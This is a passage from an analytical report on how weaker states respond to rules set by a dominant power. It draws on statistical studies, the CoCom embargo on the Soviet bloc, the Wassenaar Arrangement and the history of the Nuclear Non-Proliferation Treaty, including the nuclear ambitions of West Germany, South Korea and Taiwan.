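Cross-national statistics measure conduct, although usually in broad terms. Kurz (2013), in *Shared Norms, Hierarchical Maintenance, and International Hierarchy*, examined American relations with other countries from 1950 to 2010 to see whether punishments and rewards were associated with greater compliance. The study builds on David Lake's account of hierarchy as a bargain. Kurz classified a country as subordinate in any year when its score for security or economic dependence on the United States was above 0.2, roughly the average.

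Because Kurz had no direct record of American demands, the study measured compliance by five things Washington generally wants from other governments: respect for human rights, democracy, free-market policies, similar alliances, and agreement with the United States on important UN votes. It used regression, which estimates how closely two things move together after allowing for others such as wealth, distance and military strength. It assumed that the effect of most American actions faded over ten years.

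The table shows the statistically significant associations for subordinate states.

| American action | More compliance on | Less compliance on |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | None | UN votes, human rights |
| Military intervention against the government | Democracy | None |
| CIA installation of a new government | None | None |
| Foreign aid | UN votes | Alliances, human rights |
| CIA support for the government | None | Human rights, democracy |
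| Military intervention to support the government | None | None |

Of the 30 combinations, 2 were associated with more compliance and 6 with less. With that many tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The positive link between aid and UN votes was also small. An extra $1 billion in aid a year was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in voting agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average recipient got less than a quarter of that.

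Sanctioned subordinates scored 0.9 points lower on a human rights scale from 0 to 8. Washington often imposes sanctions because a government is abusive, and Kurz's own theory also holds that defiance provokes punishment, so the gap doesn't show that sanctions made governments more abusive. The main estimates also rely heavily on comparisons between countries, and a sanctioned country may have differed from its neighbours long before the sanctions began.

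Aid has a similar problem. During the Cold War, the United States supported many repressive governments because they opposed communism. Those governments may have given Washington what it wanted in return, such as military bases or help against guerrillas, but none of the five measures would record this. The data also omit the successful threats that Drezner described.

Sanctions were associated with a much smaller drop in UN voting agreement among subordinate states (0.04) than among other states (0.13). This fits Drezner's expectation that allies give way more readily than adversaries, though Washington may also impose milder sanctions on its allies.

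Subordinate states also tended to be more democratic and to vote with the United States more often, even without recent rewards or punishments. Kurz sees this as some support for the idea that dominant states get compliance without coercion, but acknowledges that countries which already agreed with Washington may have been more likely to become subordinate. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that sanctions and aid reliably produce general loyalty. It is much weaker evidence about a narrow demand, such as refusing a licence for one machine, where an ally can see exactly what Washington wants.

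### Leaving an organisation or building another

When a state can't get a rule changed from inside an organisation, it may leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, summarise a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, covering 198 countries and 534 organisations. They gathered it mainly from news reports and checked it against archives and other sources. About four-fifths of the cases are voluntary withdrawals, and the rest are suspensions. Withdrawals have averaged three or four a year and have not become more common.

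They combined statistical tests with case studies and concluded that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain. Countries were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if they were losing power and expected a weaker bargaining position later. Rising countries had more reason to wait. States carried out about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that left came back.

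In 2018, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It negotiated lower costs and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. This is close to Hirschman's account, in which the ability to leave gives a complaint more force. A formal say does not prevent exit, however. The United States has as much influence in international organisations as any country, yet in January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, only a handful of which were formal intergovernmental organisations.

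Statistics support the idea that states want an exit clause in case other members outvote them. In a regression analysis of international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted voting than where they needed unanimity.

Withdrawals from international organisations also seldom spread. In 2019, with about 200 withdrawals in their data, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas listed contagion among the main factors behind withdrawal, but they now say it is not the norm. Clusters tend to occur during geopolitical turmoil or when one government leaves several organisations. This is some evidence against a general fear that one exit will unravel a regime, as can happen in Clayton and colleagues' model of a payment network. But the comparison is loose because many organisations, unlike such a network, do not lose value with every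 member that leaves.

News reports record open breaks better than quiet ones, in which a government stops attending meetings or ignores a rule without formally leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also count only treaty-based organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings. This leaves out arrangements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty countries coordinate their lists of controlled technology without a treaty.

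States can also stay in an organisation and build a rival. In *Angling for Influence* (2021), Tyler Pratt argues that they do so when members' votes no longer match their power. The underrepresented states ask for more influence, the others resist, and the dissatisfied states create a body in which they have more control. Pratt tested this on development banks founded since 1944 and found that new ones were more likely when the mismatch between power and votes in the existing institutions was larger.

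A state's influence within an organisation could depend on whether it has an alternative organisation to turn to, so a simple comparison would mix cause and effect. Pratt therefore used the World Bank votes that governments allocated at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, before any of the later banks existed, so those banks cannot have caused the allocation. The weakness is that a country whose economy outgrows its votes also has more money to found a bank, and it might do so to gain influence over its neighbours even if the World Bank had treated it fairly.

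The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank suggests that states may back a new institution because they lack a say in existing ones, but also for other reasons. In 2010, members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to give China and other rising economies more votes, but the US Congress held up the change until December 2015. Until it took effect, China had less than 4 per cent of the votes. The new bank opened in January 2016 under Chinese leadership, with China holding about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block major decisions. Britain, Germany and France also joined, despite American objections. None of them was short of votes in the IMF or the World Bank, so lack of voice cannot be their reason. They more likely wanted access to projects in Asia and good relations with Beijing.

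A development bank is also much easier to replace than a chip-making machine. Governments can found a bank with money they already have, but a state that rejects American technology rules may need many years to build the equipment those rules cover. Such a state will therefore probably exit only in part, following the rules for products it cannot replace and escaping them for the rest.

None of these surveys or statistical studies isolates the effect of having a say in the rules on compliance with technology controls. Pratt's work comes closest to measuring what states do when they lack a say, but it studies the creation of banks rather than compliance with rules. A direct test would need licensing records from several governments that apply the same control list, only some of which helped write it. Researchers could then compare how often each government approved similar sales, adjusting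 for what its exporters stood to lose. Governments usually keep those records confidential.

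## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

For more than forty years, the United States and its main allies ran a joint embargo on technology for the Soviet Union and other communist states. They agreed on the rules in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body that met in Paris. Every member had a veto, and CoCom is the longest-running technology regime led by a dominant power in which weaker states could block a rule. The United States also imposed its own rules during those years, which allows a comparison of how the same allies responded to rules they had accepted and rules they had not.

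### How CoCom worked

American, British and French officials planned the embargo in 1948 and 1949, and CoCom, the committee that coordinated it, began work in January 1950. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) explains that Britain and France recruited the other European governments, which American officials thought would work better than an American approach. CoCom eventually had seventeen members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members kept it secret until 1953, when Washington revealed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not cooperating.

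No treaty bound CoCom's members. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders had ever written their agreement down. Secrecy and informality made it easier for governments to take part. West German officials told the Office that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in public.

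The members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the third, which contained "dual-use" goods with civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. All members had to agree to add or remove an item. Each government then wrote the list into its own law, licensed its exporters and punished violators. CoCom had no inspectors and could not impose penalties.

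A government whose firm wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and a single objection could block one. A government could override a refusal by invoking its national interest, but governments did this only about twelve times in the first thirty years. More often, they kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them privately.

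Every member had the same veto, but the United States used it far more than any other. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and refused 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. From 1974 to 1977 the committee refused 101 requests from other members and none from the United States, although the United States made about two-fifths of all requests. But the United States withdrew twelve of its own requests in 1976 and 1977, perhaps because it expected them to be refused.

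### The Korean War and the Battle Act

The embargo was at its widest during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. Congress also threatened the allies directly with the Battle Act of October 1951, which required the president to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, unless he found that ending it would harm American security. The threat looked formidable because American aid to Western Europe came to about $6.3 billion in 1949, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only about $1.8 billion.

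The Office of Technology Assessment collected estimates of the list's length alongside yearly figures for aid and trade.

| Date of list | Items under embargo | US aid to Western Europe that year | Western Europe's trade with the East that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| November 1951 | 270 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| January 1952 | 285 | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
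| March 1954 | 265 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| August 1954 | 170 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

Aid explains these changes poorly. The list tripled while aid fell by more than half. The list had also almost reached its full length within a month of the Battle Act's passage, too soon for the act to have caused much of the growth. Congress had made similar threats in earlier laws, so pressure may have played some part. But in 1954 the allies got the list cut by more than a third, when American aid still exceeded their trade with the East. Fear of war fits the timing better, since the list grew after the invasion of South Korea and shrank after the armistice. However, the number of items is a crude measure, because one item may cover a whole class of machines and another a single component.

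The United States never cut off aid under the Battle Act. That could mean the threat worked, as Drezner's argument about hidden successes suggests, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought it reflected American reluctance at least as much. When an ally wanted to sell something on the list, the United States could agree to an exception in CoCom, and the president could then cite the exception as a reason to continue aid. By 1954 more than three-quarters of the aid was military, and withdrawing it would have weakened the armies facing the Soviet Union. In the simple model's terms, the threatened loss was large but the chance of punishment was small. The requirement that the State Department report sales to Congress each year, by country and product, may still have deterred some of them.

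### How the allies obtained shorter lists

American officials often wanted a near-total embargo, which would have cost their own country little. According to Casey, annual US exports to Eastern Europe had already fallen from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. The European members relied more on this trade and wanted to ban only goods with clear military uses.

The veto alone could not have got the allies a shorter list, because removing an item required American consent. Their main leverage was that CoCom was voluntary. As Hirschman would expect, the possibility of leaving gave their complaints force. British Prime Minister Winston Churchill publicly called for a substantial relaxation in February 1954, and CoCom cut its list to 170 items that summer. In 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying the stricter controls that members had placed on China during the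 Korean War. Most other members followed, and CoCom dropped the distinction between China and the Soviet bloc. By July 1958 the list was down to 118 items.

Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after its members settled on a narrow embargo. Washington generally deferred to the allies on the length of the embargo list and bargained with them over enforcement. CoCom probably worked well partly because a narrow embargo required less of the allies.

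When Washington wanted stricter controls than CoCom would accept, it sometimes went around the committee. In November 1962 it tried to stop allied firms from selling large steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. American officials knew that Britain would refuse in CoCom, so they took the ban to NATO. The West German government made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain ignored the ban. Italy also kept selling pipe, as did Japan, which was not in NATO. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

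The United States made much the same request of each country, but the responses varied with how much each depended on it. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed West Germany's compliance to greater American political leverage over the country, which relied on the United States to protect West Berlin. Pressure worked on the most dependent ally but achieved little overall, because buyers could turn to suppliers in the other countries.

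### The lax 1970s

As relations with Moscow improved, the members approved more sales. The yearly value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and in the mid-1970s CoCom refused only about 2 per cent of requests. The United States made more of these requests than any other member, partly because it led the world in computers, which accounted for most of the requests' value. Lind and Mastanduno describe one case in which the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its missiles. As Washington sought more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the committee altogether.

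The Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and business people in West Germany, France and Japan at the end of the decade. It found hardly anyone who objected to banning military goods, but many who resented how the United States behaved in the committee. Members were supposed to decide on a request within 18 days, and American agencies missed that deadline most often. Some Europeans suspected that Washington was delaying their sales to help American competitors. A panel from the US National Academies later looked for evidence of this and found none, but governments that suspected it had less reason to make sacrifices themselves.

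One French spokesman said, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." European and Japanese officials generally expected exports to change only a little without CoCom, because their countries would keep their own controls on military technology. If the officials were right, their countries would have done much of what CoCom required anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same argument about treaties in general. But officials who disliked American supervision of CoCom had an obvious motive to play down its effect.

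### The pipeline crisis of 1982

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended this leniency. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, by the same National Academies panel, reports that Washington persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. But Washington could not persuade them to give up a new pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply the equipment, and European governments wanted the gas.

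In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and the Reagan administration responded by banning American exports for the pipeline. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. The extension applied American controls abroad to goods that CoCom had never agreed to embargo, and it covered contracts that the firms had already signed.

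The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to ignore the ban and deliver. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually a close ally of Reagan, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. The United States cut several of the companies off from American goods, then lifted the sanctions in November. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

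Europe would have lost jobs, contracts and fuel under the ban, so its governments had ample reason to refuse without any backlash against the pressure itself. Better evidence of backlash comes from the National Academies panel, which visited Europe and Asia in the mid-1980s and asked about American re-export rules. Under these rules, a foreign company needed Washington's permission to resell certain American goods. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* points out that no other CoCom member had such rules. The panel met strong opposition in every country, more intense than the burden on companies seemed to justify. Officials and business people objected that the rules infringed their sovereignty and implied that Washington did not trust them. However, the burden was light partly because many companies ignored the rules, and some of the anger may have reflected fear that Washington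 would start enforcing them.

During the same years, the allies accepted stricter controls through CoCom itself. Ministers or other senior officials met in January 1982, for the first time in 25 years, and again in 1983 and 1985. They agreed to tighten enforcement and added robotics, some machine tools, chipmaking equipment and software to the control list. They also settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on all but the more powerful ones.

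The contrast suggests that the allies were more willing to tighten controls they had helped write, but the two sets of rules also differed in content. CoCom's additions covered technology with fairly direct military uses, whereas the pipeline was a civilian project worth a great deal to Europe. The allies had also rejected an American proposal to add oil and gas equipment to CoCom's list, so taking that rule through the committee did not make it acceptable to them.

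### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In 1987 a serious breach of CoCom's rules became public. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines earlier in the decade. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. The machines' contribution remains disputed, since the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

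Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches. As Lind and Mastanduno recount, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the rules. French officials defended those sales, saying that the machines only slightly exceeded CoCom's limits and that the committee did not work very well. Each member's willingness to restrict sales depended on its confidence that the others were doing the same, which an agreed list could not provide if a government failed to enforce it.

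The US Senate reacted in June 1987 by voting to ban imports of all Toshiba products for at least two years. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and two of its managers, hired more export inspectors and raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. The penalties Congress passed in 1988 were much milder than the Senate's ban. They barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and kept both parent companies out of most US government contracts. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to enforce their controls more strictly and to shorten the list.

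Pressure worked this time, but it enforced a rule that Japan had already accepted. That fits Lanoszka's distinction between coercion that a state has authorised in advance and interference at the hegemon's discretion. Japan's commercial interests explain the outcome equally well. Toshiba sold far more in the United States than its subsidiary could earn in Leningrad, so Japan had much to lose and little to gain from defiance.

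### When pressure worked and what consensus added

Across these episodes, American pressure worked best when the ally depended heavily on the United States, as West Germany did in 1962, or stood to gain little by refusing, as Japan did in 1987. It failed in 1982, when several large allies resisted together and had valuable contracts to protect. Whether the allies had already agreed to the rule also fits the outcomes in 1982 and 1987, but it cannot explain why West Germany gave in over steel pipe while Britain did not.

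In *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard history of CoCom, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno attributed much of the committee's strength and weakness to American leadership. The committee was stronger when Washington accepted a limited embargo and kept to the rules itself, and weaker when Washington sought exceptions for its own exporters or tried to use the embargo for wider political ends. In a passage that Casey quotes, Mastanduno explained that each government learned through the committee what the others were willing to embargo, and so whether its own sacrifice had any strategic point. This benefit does not depend on anyone regarding the rules as legitimate, because a government may refuse a sale more readily simply from knowing that its neighbour will not take the order.

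The consensus rule also weakened enforcement of some controls. The National Academies panel found that a single objection could keep an item on the list after most members had stopped believing in the control. Those governments then supported it in name but enforced it loosely. The panel recommended keeping unanimity for adding items but allowing members to remove them with less than full agreement.

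In later work, Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind are more pessimistic. They point out that CoCom ran into serious trouble even though conditions favoured it. Its members had a common enemy that threatened most of them directly, and trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 per cent of their total trade. They also doubt that Washington can keep an embargo narrow for long, because the self-restraint that made CoCom work in the 1960s is hard for any American government to sustain. New military uses for civilian technology keep emerging, each crisis brings calls to punish the adversary, and politicians gain by accusing officials of being lax.

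Shared fear explains the changes in compliance better than the veto does, because the veto stayed the same while compliance rose and fell. Controls were widest during the Korean War, loosened with détente and tightened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. When a delegation from the National Academies toured Europe in the spring of 1990, most of the people it met thought the Soviet threat had diminished. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) reports that almost none of them wanted to abolish controls completely, but four years later the members closed CoCom. The small amount of trade at stake helps explain why the embargo lasted, but not why it tightened and loosened. A control could still cost a single company a major market, even if that market was minor for the company's country.

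The veto could still have raised compliance throughout. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria offer a rough comparison, because they had no vote in CoCom but made arrangements with the United States. By the mid-1980s they had agreed to control some goods they imported from CoCom countries. In most cases they did not control similar goods they made themselves, whereas CoCom's members did. One would expect this difference if having a say increased cooperation, but these countries had stayed out of CoCom because they were neutral, and neutrality alone could explain it.

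Better compliance might not have kept the technology from the Soviet Union. The US Defense Department estimated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, largely because of a Soviet campaign of theft and illegal purchases. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union's planned economy held it back more than CoCom did, because its factories were poor at copying and spreading the technology they obtained.

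### Designing out American parts

Extraterritorial controls also give foreign companies a reason to stop using American components. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry after the Cold War, where US firms' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. From 1999 the United States treated commercial satellites and their parts as munitions. The maker of a foreign satellite with even one such part then needed American permission to export it, and Washington would not allow a launch from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel developed a satellite without these parts and sold it to Chinese operators.

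Alcatel's satellite is a clear case of diversification, but redesign may account for only some of the lost market share. Demand for communications satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of 2001, and European manufacturers were already becoming stronger competitors. Operators also order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can shift the shares. Some customers may have avoided American suppliers because licences took too long, whether or not any manufacturer had redesigned its product. To separate these causes, we would need to compare sales to customers whom the controls affected with sales to those they hardly touched, and the two market shares don't distinguish between these groups.

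### Wassenaar and proposals for a new CoCom

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its looser replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and names no target country. It had 42 participating states, including Russia, at the end of 2023, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. They agree on common control lists by consensus, but the founding text makes the decision to allow or refuse any export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". A CoCom member could block another's sale of an embargoed item, whereas a Wassenaar state can approve a sale that another has refused, although in some cases it has to consult or notify the others.

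China's rise has revived interest in a stricter export control group. Marks (2023) called for a new CoCom directed at China, with effective means of enforcement. Bown (2023) concluded from CoCom's history that controls on equipment and know-how succeed only if the United States fully engages its allies instead of imposing unilateral bans. The export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed a successor they called "CoCom's daughter", which would also coordinate controls for purposes such as protecting human rights.

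Lind and Mastanduno accept that a formal club could align its members' rules and improve enforcement, but they advise against one. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so joining would force these governments to choose sides openly. If South Korea declined, for example, Washington might feel obliged to penalise it. They also expect that the United States would be tempted to use a formal club to pursue wider political goals, which the allies resisted in CoCom.

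The first objection is weaker now, because American rules on chips and chipmaking equipment already press allies to choose. A club whose members held a veto could at least give them some control over how far the rules go. But CoCom's veto never stopped Washington from acting outside the committee, as it did in 1962 and 1982. A new club would offer its members much more if the United States also agreed not to apply its own rules to their companies. That would be the kind of strategic restraint Ikenberry describes, which the United States never accepted under CoCom.

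For now, governments are bypassing Wassenaar's consensus rule. Russia has vetoed several additions to the control lists, and SIPRI reports that a growing number of states and the European Union have adopted such controls without Wassenaar's agreement. The EU normally updates its own list to match what the international regimes agree. Since 2025 it has also added items that its member states have committed to control outside those regimes, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The latest additions, in force since 20 November 2026, cover more data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment.

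## Nuclear technology controls and the states that accepted them

CoCom bound seventeen countries, most of which feared the same enemy. The controls on nuclear weapons technology, which some proposals for AI agreements take as a model, cover almost every state. They are also openly unequal, because a few states are allowed to keep the weapons that all the others give up.

### The treaty's bargain and its authors

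The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states build them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check that their uranium and plutonium stay in civil use. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate on disarmament.

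Washington and Moscow co-chaired the negotiations in a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva. Shaker (2016) reprints the rival drafts they submitted in 1965 and the identical ones they submitted in August 1967. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), the two superpowers agreed between themselves on the central bans on transferring and acquiring nuclear weapons. But Washington also had to bargain with its allies, so the position it took to Moscow was already a compromise with them.

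The August 1967 draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no agreed text on inspections and no separate article on disarmament (National Security Archive, *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, 2008). Mexico proposed a disarmament article that September. Burr, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the proposal to worries about "second class status" and considers Mexico's amendments critical to winning international support. By January 1968 the draft had grown from eight articles to eleven. One delegate noted with satisfaction that most of the changes came from proposals made in the Geneva committee (ENDC records).

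| What states without weapons wanted | What they got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | A promise to negotiate "in good faith" | A timetable, or the specific steps Mexico had listed |
| Inspections that would not put their industries at a disadvantage | A role for Western Europe's own inspectors, and American and British offers to open civil plants | Equal inspection duties for the nuclear powers |
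| The benefits of nuclear explosions for mining or digging canals | A promise of such explosions at low cost | The right to own the devices |
| Protection from nuclear attack | A separate Security Council resolution | A binding guarantee in the treaty |
| A limited commitment | A 25-year term, with conferences to review the treaty | An equal say in amendments, which any nuclear power can block |

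The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term gave weaker states leverage, because the nuclear powers would need their agreement to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, in a package that included new disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East. Weaker states have not had a comparable opportunity to bargain since.

Having a say in drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not ensure that states complied. West Germany won so many changes that President Lyndon Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty", according to the National Security Archive, yet Bonn hesitated for more than a year before signing. Israel and Taiwan voted for the text in the UN General Assembly in June 1968, but Israel built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, while Taiwan joined and secretly worked towards building them.

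### Three allies that considered the bomb

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a threatened ally under American nuclear protection may still want its own weapons, because it can never be sure the protection will last. Many scholars have assumed that such an ally doesn't need them. To stop the ally from seeking weapons, the protector may have to threaten to withdraw its protection while promising to continue it if the ally gives way. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of the 27 countries under American protection in the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

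West Germany had one of the strongest security guarantees. It hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, along with American nuclear weapons that its forces were trained to use if Washington released them. Its leaders were still interested in a bomb. In January 1963 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with France, which was building an independent nuclear force. American officials warned that West Germany could not side with France and keep relying on the United States, and the West German parliament added a preamble to the treaty that reaffirmed the country's ties to NATO.

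Reassurance also mattered to West Germany. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Miller points out that West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when the Johnson administration abandoned the plan. NATO then created a Nuclear Planning Group, where West German ministers could discuss nuclear strategy while the United States kept control of the weapons.

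West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in November 1969. Gerzhoy makes a good case that US protection alone had not been enough to persuade it to forgo nuclear weapons, but the effect of the US threat to withdraw that protection is hard to separate from the effect of West Germany's seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The government had also just changed, and the new chancellor, Willy Brandt, wanted better relations with Moscow.

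The link between threat and response is clearer in South Korea. The United States withdrew one of its two divisions there in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme. Under American and Canadian pressure, his government ratified the NPT in April 1975, the same month it signed a contract with a French company for a plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Late that year, American diplomats warned that the plant would endanger both civil nuclear cooperation and the wider security relationship. Seoul had refused for months to cancel the plant, but did so in January 1976. The danger from North Korea had not eased in those months, so the American threat is the most likely reason Seoul changed its position.

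Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China tested a bomb in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada and built laboratories for handling plutonium. In September 1976 it promised Washington that it would not extract plutonium. Doubts persisted, and the next year the Carter administration demanded that it dismantle the equipment. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and it complied.

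Neither government entirely gave up on nuclear weapons. Some South Korean officials talked of a bomb again after President Jimmy Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops, a plan he later shelved. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Taiwan resumed secret work in the 1980s, after the United States ended their defence treaty. It stopped in 1988, when a senior nuclear scientist who was informing for the CIA defected and Washington insisted that the reactor close. Hiding this work from inspectors suggests that the officials involved had not accepted the rule.

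### Why sanctions seem to fail

Presidents and diplomats made the threats against South Korea and Taiwan, and they could also choose not to act. Congress made punishment more automatic with the Symington Amendment of 1976, which required the United States to cut off most aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment equipment without accepting full inspections. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 added penalties for trade in plutonium extraction equipment and for nuclear tests.

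In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting them. The evidence comes from a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. States that depended heavily on the United States had the most to lose, so they did not seek weapons once the threat of sanctions became credible. The states that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose, so the United States ended up imposing sanctions on the countries least likely to give in. This is an example of Drezner's point about hidden successes.

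The theory also accounts for the three allies, which took their first steps towards a bomb before Washington had a reputation for punishing such programmes. Miller suggests this may be why West Germany did not expect such harsh pressure.

Dependence is an awkward measure, though, because the states that rely most on the United States also tend to be the ones it protects. They might have stayed non-nuclear because they were content with that protection as much as out of fear. Miller also expects dependent states to be more receptive to norms that Washington promotes, which is a third possible reason. The timing supports fear as the explanation, since American allies were also protected in the 1950s and 1960s and several pursued weapons anyway. But the NPT took effect in 1970, so the treaty could explain part of the later decline in such attempts.

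The threat lost its force in Pakistan when the United States needed the country's help with something else. The Carter administration cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, American officials wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to the programme but would set the matter aside for now, according to a review in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. Congress allowed aid to resume in 1981, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

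The treaty's promise of civil technology can make threats more effective. Nuclear power brings a country technically closer to a bomb, but Miller argues in later work that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, since a country with reactors has more to lose. South Korea's planned power stations gave the United States something to withhold in 1975.

### Whether the treaty itself reduces proliferation

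Few NPT members have ever tried to build a bomb, but many never wanted one, which makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes different hypothetical types of member. One has no interest in weapons, so joining changes nothing. Another wants weapons but joins under pressure, and inspections and possible sanctions then make it harder to build them. A third joins under one government and regrets it under the next. All three look the same in a dataset, and any state that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

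Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS discusses, 6 found less proliferation among treaty members, and the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem by matching. They used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14 per cent yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members.

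If those figures are right, membership cuts the probability by more than four-fifths. However, matching adjusts only for what researchers can observe, and they can't observe a government's secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The finding is the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters, but it doesn't show whether members held back because of inspections, fear of punishment or respect for the rule.

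### Superpowers as enforcers

Some scholars see the NPT as a grand bargain that most states accept because it benefits them. Others see it as a cartel of nuclear powers that keeps everyone else out. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two views in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states would rather live without nuclear weapons if their neighbours do the same, so they comply voluntarily. A few want weapons regardless, and the superpowers coerce them. The superpowers can police these few states but could not police a hundred. The states that comply voluntarily also need to know that someone will stop the rest.

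In 1968, some states refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because a neighbour would not sign. According to the National Security Archive, Pakistan refused because of India, and Argentina and Chile refused because of Brazil.

The superpowers have to act together, because otherwise each could leave the burden of enforcement to the other or court the state being punished. In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa and told the United States. Pressure from both of them and from other Western governments led South Africa to abandon the test site, but it went on to build six bombs before giving them up. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and the data supported the model's predictions.

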